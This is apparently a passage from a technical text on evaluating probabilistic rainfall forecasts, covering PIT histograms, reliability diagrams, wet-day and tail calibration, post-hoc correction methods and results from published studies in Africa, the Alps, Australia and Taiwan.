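Calibration conditions form a hierarchy, which Resin and colleagues set out in detail. Auto-calibration is at the top and implies probabilistic calibration, which a PIT histogram checks. Probabilistic calibration does not imply auto-calibration, as the two-season example shows. Gneiting and Ranjan had conjectured that even probabilistic and marginal calibration together do not imply it, and *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* proved this with an example small enough to check by hand.

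In rainfall terms, only 0, 5 or 20 mm can fall, and the forecaster issues each of three forecasts equally often. Station A in the table has the outcome frequencies from that proof. Station B has the same forecasts, but its outcome frequencies come from an example by Resin and colleagues. The "PIT quarters" columns give the share of cases that the interval PIT places in each quarter of the histogram.

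| Forecast chance of 0, 5, 20 mm | Outcomes at A | PIT quarters at A | Outcomes at B | PIT quarters at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 25%, 25%, 10%, 40% | 0%, 25%, 75% | 0%, 0%, 25%, 75% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 75%, 0% | 25%, 75%, 0%, 0% |
| Average | 33%, 33%, 33% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 17%, 50%, 33% | 17%, 33%, 17%, 33% |

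Station A's histogram is flat, and each amount of rain occurs as often as the forecasts predict on average. But on days when the forecast chance of 5 mm is 50%, that amount falls 80% of the time.

Reliability diagrams for dry days and for 20 mm do not show the error either. For instance, among days with a 25% forecast chance of 20 mm, that amount falls on 40% of those with the first forecast and 10% of those with the second, an average of 25%. Only a reliability diagram for the middle category shows the error, with an observed frequency of 80% where the forecast gives 50%, and 10% where it gives 25%.

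For yes-or-no outcomes, by contrast, probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration coincide. A short argument shows why when the forecasts take a limited number of values. If the only question is whether a day is dry, forecasts with dry probability p and true dry frequency q contribute a height of q/p to the left of p and (1 − q)/(1 − p) to the right. The histogram can therefore change height only at the values of p that the forecaster uses. If it is flat, there is no step at any of them, so

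q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p),

which is true only when q = p. A flat histogram of dry-or-wet forecasts thus establishes that their probabilities are right, given enough data and sufficiently fine bins. The result does not carry over to forecasts of amounts, because many different forecasts can share the same p.

Double PIT calibration neither implies probabilistic calibration nor follows from it. It requires the plain PIT values, F(y), to have the distribution they would have if every forecast were right. If the three forecasts in the table were right, a plain PIT of 0.5 would occur in 25% of cases. At station A it occurs in 20%, so the forecasts fail the double PIT check despite their flat histogram.

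At station B the forecasts pass the double PIT check, although their histogram is far from flat. A dry day under the first forecast and a 5 mm day under the third both have a plain PIT of 0.5. The dry day never happens and the 5 mm day happens three times as often as forecast, but their combined frequency matches the forecasts.

When forecast distributions have no jumps, the two conditions are equivalent. Resin and colleagues suggest that the two checks might complement each other for ordered categories, and the same reasoning supports using both for rainfall. But forecasts can pass both checks without being auto-calibrated, as the two-season forecasts do.

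### Forecasts designed to pass calibration tests

The failures so far could all happen by accident, but a forecaster can also design a useless forecast to pass the usual tests. Taylor (2020) constructed one in *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration*. For each period, the forecaster draws a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1, then assigns probability u to an impossibly low value and 1 − u to an impossibly high one. Any real outcome lies between the two, where the CDF equals u. The PIT is therefore always u, so the PIT values are uniform and independent.

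Taylor tried this on simulated series in which each value is 0.5 or 0.9 times the previous one plus normal noise. One of the tests, Berkowitz's, converts the PIT values to the normal scale and checks their mean, variance and the correlation between successive values. At the 5% level, it rejected the strategic forecast in 4.9% to 6.4% of series, about as often as it rejected the true model. Rejection rates were much higher, at 63% and 96%, for honest forecasts from a model with coefficients estimated from only ten observations. The test also rejected the climatological forecast in almost every series with at least 100 forecasts, because that forecast's PIT values depended on one another.

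The strategic forecast had a much worse CRPS than the true model. With a coefficient of 0.5 and the largest samples, it scored 7.69, compared with 0.56 for the true model. Taylor concedes that a score or a look at the forecasts would probably reveal such an extreme case. But nobody inspects every forecast in a competition with thousands of series, and some studies report only calibration. A forecaster could also improve the score by choosing less extreme values, or values that make the mean of the distribution match a good single-valued forecast.

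Taylor addresses this by adding the forecast median to Berkowitz's regression, because the PIT of an auto-calibrated forecast cannot depend on the forecast. With the strategic forecast, a high u puts the median at the low value and gives a high PIT, so the median and the PIT are strongly related. The extended test rejected the strategic forecast in every series with 100 or more forecasts. With only ten forecasts, it rejected the true model in 32% to 65% of series, so it is unsuitable for very short records.

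The trick is slightly harder with rainfall, because no amount lies below zero. If the forecaster puts the probability u on zero, dry days get randomised PIT values between 0 and u, and the histogram is too high on the left. A forecaster who knows only the long-run dry frequency q can avoid this by giving zero the probability q every day and dividing the rest at random between a trace just above the dry threshold and 1,000 mm. The PIT values are then spread evenly from 0 to q on dry days and from q to 1 on wet days, so the histogram is flat.

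Where more than half of all days are dry, the median is zero every day, so adding it would not expose this version. Taylor's alternative, the skewness of the forecast distribution, would still work. A simpler check is to group the wet days by the forecast probability of more than 10 mm of rain. The PIT values of the wet days are all close to 1 when that probability is close to zero, and all just above q when it is at its highest.

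## Checking dry days, rain amounts and heavy rain separately

The shape of a pooled PIT histogram often does not show whether a forecaster should correct the chance of rain, the amounts or both. Checking them separately can show which needs correcting. A reliability diagram tests the chance of rain, and a rescaled PIT tests the amounts on wet days. With a higher threshold, the same two tools test forecasts of heavy rain.

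### Reliability diagrams for rain

The forecast chance of rain is 1 − p. To draw a reliability diagram for it:

1. Sort the days into groups with similar forecast chances of rain.
2. For each group, calculate the average forecast chance and the share of days on which it rained.
3. Plot the share of wet days (vertical) against the average forecast chance (horizontal).

In a reliability diagram, reliable forecasts give points near the diagonal, and points below it mean that the forecast chance of rain is too high. The earlier example had forecasts with p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, whose true dry frequencies were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their PIT histogram slopes down to the right, as it would if the forecast amounts were too high. In the reliability diagram, forecast chances of 80%, 50% and 20% go with rain on 70%, 40% and 10% of days. All three points lie 10 percentage points below the diagonal, so the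 error is in the forecast chance of rain.

The same diagram works for any rain amount t, with the forecast probability of exceeding t on the horizontal axis. It checks what *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* calls threshold calibration, which means that among cases with the same value of F(t), the share of outcomes at or below t equals F(t). Auto-calibrated forecasts meet this condition at every t.

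*Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities* (Hamill, 2026) gives an example of a fault that such a diagram exposes. A simple baseline forecasts six-hour rainfall by adding random draws from six hourly forecasts, as if the hours were independent. When it gave about a 90% chance of at least 0.25 mm, 12 hours ahead, that much fell only about 77% of the time. If six hours each had an independent 32% chance of rain, the chance of at least one wet hour would be 90%, but real wet hours cluster together, so the true chance is lower. Hamill's neural network accounts for the relation between hours, and its 90% forecasts came true about 90% of the time.

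### Choosing the groups

Postprocessed forecasts seldom repeat a probability exactly, so the analyst has to group them, and the choice of groups can change how well calibrated they appear. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and the three diagrams look drastically different. This is unsurprising because ten bins leave only about nine days in each. If the true chance of rain is 50%, the observed frequency over nine days has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

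Their alternative, CORP, needs no bins chosen in advance. It assumes only that the frequency of rain does not decrease as the forecast probability rises. The algorithm starts with each forecast value on its own and merges neighbours whenever the lower forecast has the higher observed frequency. Suppose it was dry after forecasts of 10% and 30%, and wet after forecasts of 20%, 60% and 80%. The observed frequency is 1 for the 20% forecast and 0 for the 30% forecast, so the two merge into a group with frequency 0.5. For the raw ensemble at Niamey, the method put forecasts from 17% to 38% in one group, where it rained on 12.5% of days, and forecasts from 40% to 81% in another, where it rained on 48.1%.

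Bins still work in a large record. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) starts with 101 narrow bins and merges them to balance the number of cases, but limits each bin's width to 0.1. Without that limit, the few high probabilities would all fall into one very broad bin. The paper also plots each point at the average forecast in its bin instead of the midpoint. In a dry season, forecasts between 0 and 10% might average 2%. If they are perfectly calibrated, it rains on 2% of those days, and a point plotted at 5% would wrongly suggest that the forecast probabilities were too high.

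Dimitriadis and colleagues provide consistency bands, which surround the diagonal and show how far reliable forecasts would stray from it by chance, and confidence bands, which surround the estimated curve. Both assume independent cases. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) instead adds 95% bands to CORP diagrams by resampling blocks of cases 1,000 times, which is safer for daily weather. It also adds a small histogram of the forecast probabilities to show where the curve is based on few cases.

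Raw ensemble forecasts can be grouped by the number of wet members, but Dirkson and Buehner (2025) note in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that small ensembles tend to tilt the reliability curve towards overconfidence, even when the members are consistent with the truth. For example, suppose the true chance of rain varies evenly between 0 and 1 from day to day, and each of five members is wet with that day's chance. When k members are wet, the probability of rain is (k + 1)/7, so it rains on 14% of the days when no member is wet and 86% of the days when all five are. With 50 members, the probability is (k + 1)/52, and the two figures are 2% and 98%. The rank histogram is flat for both ensemble sizes.

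### The PIT of amounts on wet days

For a day with rain, the wet-case PIT is

(F(y) − p) / (1 − p).

For the forecast with p = 0.6 and a tail that halves every 4 mm, 8 mm of rain gives F(y) = 0.9 and a wet-case PIT of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. This means that three quarters of the forecast's 40% chance of rain was for amounts up to 8 mm.

Auto-calibrated forecasts make this value uniform on wet days. To prove it, take all the days with one forecast F, where p is below 1 and the curve rises continuously above zero. Write V for the wet-case PIT. For any v between 0 and 1, V ≤ v means that F(Y) is at most p + (1 − p)v. Since the outcomes follow F,

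P(Y > 0 and V ≤ v) = p + (1 − p)v − p = (1 − p)v.

The chance of rain is 1 − p, so dividing by it gives

P(V ≤ v, given Y > 0) = v.

The result does not depend on p, so the analyst can pool wet days from all forecasts. It also holds when the forecast chance of rain is wrong, as long as the positive amounts follow the forecast. If the true chance of rain is 1 − q, then 1 − q replaces 1 − p in both steps and cancels again.

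This is the property that separates faults in the amounts from faults in the chance of rain. Return to the dry-region forecasts with a correct p of 0.9 and twice the true rain amounts, whose ten-bin PIT histogram is flat. Let S be the true chance that a wet day exceeds the observed amount y, which is 2^(−y/4). The forecast chance is 2^(−y/8), or √S, so V = 1 − √S. Since S is itself uniform on wet days,

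P(V ≤ v) = P(S ≥ (1 − v)²) = 1 − (1 − v)².

The lowest tenth of the wet-case histogram now holds 19% of the wet cases and the highest 1%. The only point in the reliability diagram for rain is on the diagonal, at 10%. A forecast with the opposite fault has the right rain amounts but gives p = 0.9 when only 80% of days are dry. Its wet-case histogram is flat, and its point in the reliability diagram is at a forecast probability of 10% and an observed frequency of 20%.

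Checking rain amounts on wet days alone reduces the sample. If 10% of days are wet, 1,000 days leave 100 cases. By chance, each of ten bars would hold about 4 to 16 cases, so bars of 19 and 1 stand out, but a subtler error may not. When exponential forecast amounts are too large by a factor c, the mean wet-case PIT is 1/(c + 1). If amounts are 25% too large, the mean is 0.444, only 1.9 standard deviations below 1/2 with 100 cases. Detecting a 10% excess equally clearly would take about 550 wet days, or 15 years of data at this station.

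Some wet days have no wet-case PIT because the forecast gave no chance of rain. The analyst should report how many such days there are, since leaving them out removes the forecast's worst failures from the check. As in the ordinary PIT, p must reflect the gauge's dry threshold.

Allen, Bhend and colleagues mention rainfall above zero as a suitable use of this rescaling, but for ensembles they advise it only when about ten or more members are likely to exceed the threshold. A 50-member ensemble with a 10% chance of rain has only about five wet members. Using ranks partly avoids this problem. If the ensemble is consistent, and k members and the observation are wet, the k + 1 wet amounts are interchangeable, so the observation is equally likely to have any rank among them. Drawing a random point within the slot for that rank, as the unified PIT does, therefore gives a uniform value for any k.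 But when k = 0 this value is just noise, and when k = 1 it shows only whether the observation exceeded the one wet member.

### Selecting cases by what fell

A common mistake is to draw an ordinary PIT histogram for wet days alone. This makes even perfect forecasts look miscalibrated, as does selecting only days above 12 mm. If every forecast gives a dry day a probability of p = 0.6, all the PIT values for wet days exceed 0.6, so the first six tenths of the histogram are empty.

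When p varies, the empty part of the histogram fills in and the mistake is harder to notice. In the clipped-normal example, where every forecast is perfect, the ten bins hold 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19% of the wet days. This is the exact mirror image of the wet-case histogram for doubled amounts, so the analyst would conclude that perfect forecasts give far too little rain.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a perfect forecaster and an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean absolute error of the single-valued forecasts was 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the extremist had the smaller error. Many of those outcomes were high partly by chance, which benefits a forecaster who always predicts too high.

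Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir say that an analyst must choose a subset independently of the observations, because the forecaster does not know the outcome when issuing the forecast. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) similarly recommends grouping cases by the prediction and averaging the outcomes in each group. For rainfall, an analyst should either group cases by what was known when the forecast was issued or rescale the forecast to the selected range of amounts.

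For example, one can select every day on which the forecast chance of more than 12 mm was at least 20%, regardless of how much rain fell, and plot the ordinary randomised PIT histogram. If the forecasts are auto-calibrated, the outcomes on those days still follow the forecast distributions and the histogram is flat, though raw ensembles need the caution described earlier. Alternatively, one can select the days with more than 12 mm of observed rain and plot a histogram of (F(y) − F(12))/(1 − F(12)).

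Some selections depend on the outcome less obviously. On days when a river flooded or a neighbouring gauge recorded 20 mm, a lot of rain probably fell at the station too. Rescaling does not help with these selections, because they do not correspond to any fixed range of amounts at the station.

### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, check heavy rain in two parts. For a high threshold t, the occurrence ratio is

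(number of observations above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t).

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts underestimate how often rainfall exceeds t. The size of the exceedances is a separate matter, for which they use the excess PIT,

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

At t = 0, the excess PIT is the wet-case PIT. They also combine the occurrence ratio and the excess PITs in one curve. For each u between 0 and 1, the curve's height is the number of exceedances with an excess PIT of at most u, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. The curve should follow the diagonal, and its height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio.

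With the doubled amounts, the forecasts give a 2.5% chance of more than 16 mm. Over 10,000 days, these probabilities add up to 250 expected days above 16 mm, but only about 63 occur, so the ratio of observed to expected is 0.25. An exponential tail keeps its shape above any threshold, so 19% of the excess PIT values again lie in the lowest tenth. The combined curve is therefore at 0.19 × 0.25 = 0.05 when u = 0.1 and at 0.25 when u = 1, and it is always below the diagonal. Errors in either the chance of exceeding the threshold or the size of the excess could pull the curve down, so the two parts need separate plots as well.

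Checking only one part is not enough. A forecast can have the right distribution of amounts above 16 mm and still give double the true chance of reaching 16 mm. It can also give the right chance of reaching every threshold but the wrong distribution of amounts above it, as in this simplified version of the authors' "misinformed forecaster". The chance of exceeding an amount halves every 4 mm on half of the wet days and every 16 mm on the other half. The forecaster issues each distribution on a randomly chosen half of the wet days, so the occurrence ratio is 1 at every threshold. However, 89% of the falls above 16 mm come from days with the heavier tail, and on half of those the forecaster had issued the lighter one, so about 30% of the excess PIT values lie in the top tenth.

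Tail calibration is formally defined as a limit as the threshold rises towards the largest possible amount. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it at a fixed threshold t, which is all that a finite record can test. Auto-calibration implies that both parts hold, but a flat PIT histogram does not guarantee either. The occurrence ratio is an average, so errors in different seasons can cancel out. A reliability diagram for the event that rainfall exceeds t is a stricter check.

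Allen, Koh and colleagues applied their diagnostics to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They postprocessed the ensemble with a censored logistic and a censored GEV distribution. The logistic forecasts had the better CRPS, by about 1%, and would have looked reliable in standard checks. But at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm their tails were clearly too light, and the team judged only the GEV forecasts to be tail calibrated.

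Their significance tests gave more mixed results than that verdict suggests. For the GEV forecasts, the p-values for the excess PIT were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 at the three thresholds, and those for the number of exceedances were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04. The low values probably overstate the evidence of a fault, because the tests treat all cases as independent although neighbouring stations share storms. The value of 0.83 is also only weak evidence of good calibration, because only about 0.5% of the observations exceed 15 mm.

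Standard tests of uniformity seem valid here when cases are independent, although Allen, Bhend and colleagues warned that they are invalid because the number of exceedances is random. If the forecasts are correct, each excess PIT is still uniform once we know which days exceeded the threshold, so a test can treat the number of exceedances as fixed.

### How high a threshold the record allows

A higher threshold represents extreme rain better but leaves fewer cases. The table assumes 1,000 independent days, all with the same forecast (p = 0.6 and a tail that halves every 4 mm). It gives the ranges that contain about 95% of results when the forecasts are perfect.

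| Threshold | Expected exceedances | Occurrence ratio | Mean excess PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 400 | 0.92–1.08 | 0.47–0.53 |
| 4 mm | 200 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.46–0.54 |
| 8 mm | 100 | 0.81–1.19 | 0.44–0.56 |
| 16 mm | 25 | 0.61–1.39 | 0.39–0.61 |

With a threshold of 16 mm, forecasts that understate the frequency of heavy rain by a quarter would often pass the check. Three quarters of the exceedances are between 16 and 24 mm, so the check also provides almost no evidence about calibration at 50 mm.

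Pooling stations adds cases, but they are not all independent. Rainfall above a single threshold in millimetres can also be routine at a mountain station and rare on the plain. Setting each station's threshold at a high quantile of its past rainfall accounts for this difference, and it satisfies the selection rule because the threshold is known in advance.

### Correcting the tail above a threshold

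A forecaster who finds miscalibration in the tail can address it during or after training. Wessel and colleagues added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the function that their wind-speed models minimise in training. This made forecasts of extreme wind in the UK more reliable but worsened overall calibration.

*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, November 2026) presents PostTail, a method that corrects finished forecasts without retraining.

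1. Choose the threshold t in advance, for example the amount at which a drainage system overflows, and set aside past forecasts and outcomes that played no part in training.
2. From these cases, fit a smooth curve r that converts the forecast probability of exceeding t into the observed frequency.
3. Calculate the cumulative distribution of the excess PIT values, s.
4. For each new forecast, set P′ = r(1 − F(t)) and build the corrected distribution from two pieces:

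F′(y) = (1 − P′) × F(y)/F(t) for y ≤ t,

F′(y) = 1 − P′ + P′ × s((F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t))) for y > t.

If r and s are exact, the corrected forecasts have reliable exceedance probabilities and uniform excess PIT values at t. The method requires F(t) to lie strictly between 0 and 1, because there is no tail to reshape if no ensemble member exceeds t.

For rainfall, correcting the exceedance probability also changes the forecast chance of a dry day. Applied at 16 mm to the forecasts with doubled amounts, the method uses the true exceedance probability, 0.00625, and s(u) = 1 − (1 − u)², which together make the distribution above 16 mm exactly right. But it spreads the probability removed from the tail proportionally over everything below 16 mm, including zero, so the forecast chance of a dry day rises from 0.9, which was correct, to 0.9 × 0.99375/0.975 = 0.917. The distribution of amounts below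 16 mm also keeps its old shape. With t = 0, the same formulas would have left p unchanged and corrected every amount. The reliability diagram for rain is therefore worth redrawing after any correction of the tail.

Shahroudi and Kull tested PostTail on eight public datasets, none of them about rainfall, with the threshold at the 90% quantile of the training outcomes. PostTail reduced the average gap between the combined curve and the diagonal from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points. Recalibrating the whole PIT distribution reduced it only to 16.5, and adding a tail penalty during training reduced it only to 15.0. In a simulation where the tail errors of two groups cancelled out in the pooled PIT histogram, the gap was 6.48 points after recalibrating the whole distribution and 3.58 after PostTail.

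In further simulations with very few exceedances, the full correction could make calibration worse. Shrinking s towards the diagonal remedies this by keeping the tail closer to the original forecast. Shrinkage matters because s is estimated imprecisely when there are few exceedances. By a standard bound, with m independent exceedances there is a 95% chance that the estimated s lies within about 1.36/√m of the true curve everywhere. This margin is 0.14 for 100 exceedances and 0.30 for 20, the number in 1,000 days if 2% of them exceed the threshold. At such a station, a forecaster should shrink the correction heavily and test it on days not used to estimate r and s.

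## What the diagrams showed in published rainfall studies

Researchers have used PIT histograms, rank histograms and summary indices to check rainfall forecasts in climates from the Sahel to the Alps. How much we can conclude from each diagram depends on where the researchers placed the dry cases and what else they compared the forecasts with.

### Tall first bars in raw ensembles

Vogel and colleagues checked forecasts for northern tropical Africa against 132 gauges in the monsoon seasons (May to mid-October) of 2007 to 2014. Most of the rain there comes from large thunderstorm systems that global models are too coarse to resolve. The main test used one-day totals from the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The histograms have 20 bins and show the unified PIT, which randomises the PIT value for dry cases.

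At the Guinea Coast, about 56% of the observations lay below the smallest of the 52 ensemble members. In a consistent ensemble, no more than 1 in 53 (1.9%) would. Tied zeros cannot explain the excess, because a dry observation lies below the smallest member only if all 52 members forecast rain. With 20 bins, the first bar of the histogram is at least 11 times as high as it should be. The histograms show the 2014 season, but the result was much the same in other years.

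Vogel and colleagues found strong underdispersion and a wet bias. Much of the error was in the forecast chance of rain, judging by their Brier scores. For rain above 0.2 mm at the Guinea Coast, the raw ensemble scored 0.48, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. Traces too small for a gauge to register cannot fully explain this, because the score counts only amounts above 0.2 mm as rain. The mismatch between gauges and grid boxes cannot fully explain it either, because the one-day chances of rain remained unreliable when checked against satellite estimates averaged over boxes of 5° by 2°.

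Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2017), in *Fine-Tuning Nonhomogeneous Regression for Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts*, found a similar first bar in a very different climate. They studied 10 stations in North and South Tyrol, where the ECMWF model's 32 km grid smoothed out the Alpine valleys and ridges. The rank histogram of the 51-member ensemble has a high peak at rank 1 and an excess at rank 52. All 51 members forecast some rain in 62% of cases, and the Brier score for rain was 0.42. But any amount above zero counted as rain, so model drizzle may explain part of the peak.

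Unanimously dry forecasts were much better. At Innsbruck, it almost never rained when all 51 members predicted no rain, so the ensemble's zero probability of rain was nearly right. A rank histogram cannot show this, because it spreads such cases evenly over all the ranks.

These results describe the forecasting systems of their time. Later versions of the same ensembles need their own checks.

### Nearly flat histograms after correction

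Vogel and colleagues corrected the African forecasts in two ways, with a censored GEV distribution and with Bayesian model averaging. They fitted both methods to data from the preceding 20 days in the same region, and both gave nearly flat histograms. A climatological forecast, which used the gauge's records from within two days of the same calendar date in the previous 30 years, also gave nearly flat histograms.

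The CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution, does differ between these forecasts. The table gives its average in millimetres over the eight seasons, and lower values are better.

| Forecast | West Sahel | East Sahel | Guinea Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF ensemble | 4.50 | 2.63 | 6.99 |
| Climatology | 3.75 | 2.08 | 5.28 |
| Censored GEV | 3.75 | 2.15 | 5.25 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 3.71 | 2.07 | 5.20 |

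At the Guinea Coast, Bayesian model averaging beat climatology by only 1.5%. It was better in all eight seasons, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if the two were equally good. The improvement is probably real, though too small to matter to most users. The flat histograms support the claim that correction removed the bias and underdispersion, but they are not evidence that the ensemble contained much information about the next day's rain.

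The ensemble did somewhat better over large areas. When checked against satellite averages over the 5° by 2° boxes at the Guinea Coast, the corrected forecasts had a CRPS of 0.95, compared with 1.07 for climatology and 4.22 for the raw ensemble.

For rainfall forecasts in the Alps, Gebetsberger and colleagues compared a censored normal distribution with a censored logistic one, which has heavier tails and also suited the three-day totals at Innsbruck Airport. They predicted each tenth of the cases with a model fitted to the other nine tenths and drew PIT histograms with 40 bins. The logistic histograms were flatter than the normal ones. For both distributions, the histograms were flatter for six-hour totals than for 24-hour totals.

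The paper does not specify where the dry cases went in these histograms, but judging by the difference between the six-hour and 24-hour results, the team probably spread them out, which is the correct treatment. Six-hour totals are zero more often, so the plain PIT would normally have made their histograms less flat.

If so, the flatter six-hour histograms are weak evidence of better calibration, because with more dry cases, less of the histogram reflects errors in the rainfall amounts. A better test is the reliability part of the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. The table gives its median for the models shown in the histograms. In the table, heavy rain means rainfall above the station's 97% quantile.

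| Event and distribution | 24-hour totals | 6-hour totals |
|---|---|---|
| Any rain, censored normal | 0.0095 | 0.0055 |
| Any rain, censored logistic | 0.0053 | 0.0039 |
| Heavy rain, censored normal | 0.0038 | 0.0044 |
| Heavy rain, censored logistic | 0.0036 | 0.0037 |

The chance of rain was better calibrated for six-hour totals, but the chance of heavy rain was not. The logistic distribution also helped most with the chance of any rain, although its heavier tail was meant for large amounts. The two distributions had almost the same CRPS over 24 hours, at 1.192 mm for the normal and 1.193 mm for the logistic, but the PIT histogram showed a difference between them.

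### An index instead of a diagram

Schepen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian modelling method for post-processing daily sub-seasonal to seasonal rainfall forecasts*, had too many forecasts to show a diagram for each. They corrected an Australian climate model's forecasts of daily rainfall up to 100 days ahead, for 12 catchments of 100 to 119,000 km². Dry cases received a random PIT value between 0 and p, the pseudo-PIT of Wang and Robertson. Box plots then summarised the results with the index

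α = 1 − (2/n) Σ |uₜ − t/(n + 1)|,

where uₜ is the t-th smallest of n PIT values. This is 1 minus twice the alpha score, so 1 is a perfect result.

Each index value covers 23 forecasts, one for each year from 1990 to 2012, for a given catchment, starting date and lead time. With so few cases, perfect forecasts would have an average index of about 0.87, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A box centred near 0.87 is therefore as good as one can expect. In a very dry catchment, the index may be almost uninformative. If all 23 days were dry and the forecasts gave a probability of nearly 1 to no rain, the PIT values are random numbers, so the index again averages 0.87.

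The raw forecasts had the lowest index values. The new method did better than quantile mapping, which replaces each forecast amount with the observed amount at the same quantile of the past record. The index alone can't show whether bias or spread made the difference, but the two methods had similar biases in daily amounts, and Schepen and colleagues concluded that the new method had the better spread.

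Their results for accumulated totals show that a daily diagram can miss unrealistic day-to-day patterns. The method first draws each day's ensemble separately, so a member's wet days don't cluster as real ones do. A second step, the Schaake shuffle, reorders the members to follow the day-to-day patterns of past years. The shuffle leaves every daily distribution, and hence the daily index, unchanged, but it made the totals over longer periods much more reliable. For example, if the correlation between daily amounts is 0.2 one day apart, 0.04 two days apart and so on, long totals have about 1.5 times the variance they would have if the days were independent. Forecast totals without the shuffle would then be too narrow by a factor of about 1.2, even if every daily histogram were flat.

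Robertson, Shrestha and Wang (2013), in *Post-processing rainfall forecasts from numerical weather prediction models for short-term streamflow forecasting*, avoided the question of where to put zeros in a PIT diagram by using reliability diagrams for two events: less than 0.2 mm and more than 5 mm in three hours. They treated 0.2 mm as the smallest amount that most of their gauges could measure. At a gauge near the centre of the Ovens catchment in south-eastern Australia, the forecast probability of less than 0.2 mm was reliable on both days of the forecast. The probability of more than 5 mm was reliable on the first day and seemed less reliable on the second, but the group with the highest forecast probabilities held very few forecasts. The study had only about 600 forecasts, from 20 months. Two reliability diagrams check the chance of rain separately from the chance of a large amount, but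 they leave all other amounts unchecked.

### Correcting forecasts with their own PIT values

PIT values can also serve to correct a forecast. Wang, Tzeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*, first shift and rescale the ensemble members to remove the main errors of location and spread. They then compute randomised PIT values for a set of past cases and let C(u) be, apart from a small adjustment, the share of those values at or below u. The corrected forecast is roughly

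F′(y) = C(F(y)).

For example, if only 80% of past observations fell at or below the forecasts' 90% quantile, C(0.9) is 0.8, and the method relabels the 90% quantile as the 80% quantile. It likewise changes the forecast probability of zero rain from p to C(p).

The test used 3,649 one-day forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble for 2018 to 2022, from the public WeatherBench 2 archive. The observations came from ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather. The cases were split at random into 1,204 for the shift and rescaling, 1,204 for the curve C and 1,241 for testing. The randomised PIT breaks ties by the same rule as the unified PIT.

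For average rainfall over Europe, the probability mass at zero hardly matters, because some rain falls somewhere in Europe almost every day. Single grid cells over Taiwan are a harder test. The table compares the raw ensemble with the version whose first step depends on the season, the wind, the moisture in the air and the raw ensemble. The Cramér–von Mises statistic is essentially the number of cases times the average squared gap between the PIT diagram and the diagonal.

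| Cell | Cramér–von Mises, raw | Corrected | Share inside 90% intervals, raw | Corrected | CRPS, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-west | 12.67 | 0.17 | 76.3% | 87.0% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| North-west | 7.40 | 0.23 | 73.7% | 89.0% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| South-east | 0.50 | 0.11 | 82.0% | 88.9% | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| North-east | 5.30 | 0.10 | 73.4% | 89.5% | 1.75 | 1.66 |

In the south-west, the typical gap between the PIT diagram and the diagonal fell from √(12.67/1,241) = 0.10 to 0.01 after correction. For independent cases and perfect forecasts, the statistic averages 0.17 and exceeds 0.46 only 5% of the time. The curve C also has sampling error, which roughly doubles both figures for the corrected forecasts, to 0.34 and 0.94. All four corrected values are well below 0.94.

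A weakness of the statistic is that it gives little weight to errors at the two ends of the PIT range, where underdispersion is easiest to see. In the south-eastern cell, its raw value of 0.50 is barely above the 5% limit, yet only 82% of outcomes fell inside the 90% intervals. A perfect ensemble of 50 members would reach about 88%.

Over Europe, the same ensemble's 90% intervals for average rainfall contained 92.9% of the outcomes, so they were slightly too wide, whereas its intervals for single cells in Taiwan were far too narrow. Whether the ensemble is underdispersed therefore depends on the quantity and the area.

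The method is designed to make the pooled PIT uniform, so the flat histograms after correction show only that the correction carried over to new cases, not that the forecasts are calibrated in each kind of weather. In one of the team's simulations, a corrected forecast passed the pooled check although its calibration varied with the conditions. The CRPS improved by about 4% on average over the four Taiwanese cells. The test gives almost no information about extremes, because each cell had only four to seven cases above 80 mm.

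The random split makes the test easier too. The forecasts start every 12 hours and cover 24 hours, so successive totals share 12 hours of rain. About 88% of the test cases overlap with at least one case that the team used for fitting. A test on a later year would be stricter.

The first step can also disturb the zeros. It works on the logarithm of the amount plus 0.1 mm, and on that scale an upward shift of 0.1 turns a dry member into one with 0.01 mm. A dry observation then ranks below all the members that were dry instead of tying with them, and the curve C has to correct the error. The forecaster can prevent this with a dry threshold that resets such small values to zero.

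### Zeros on fine grids

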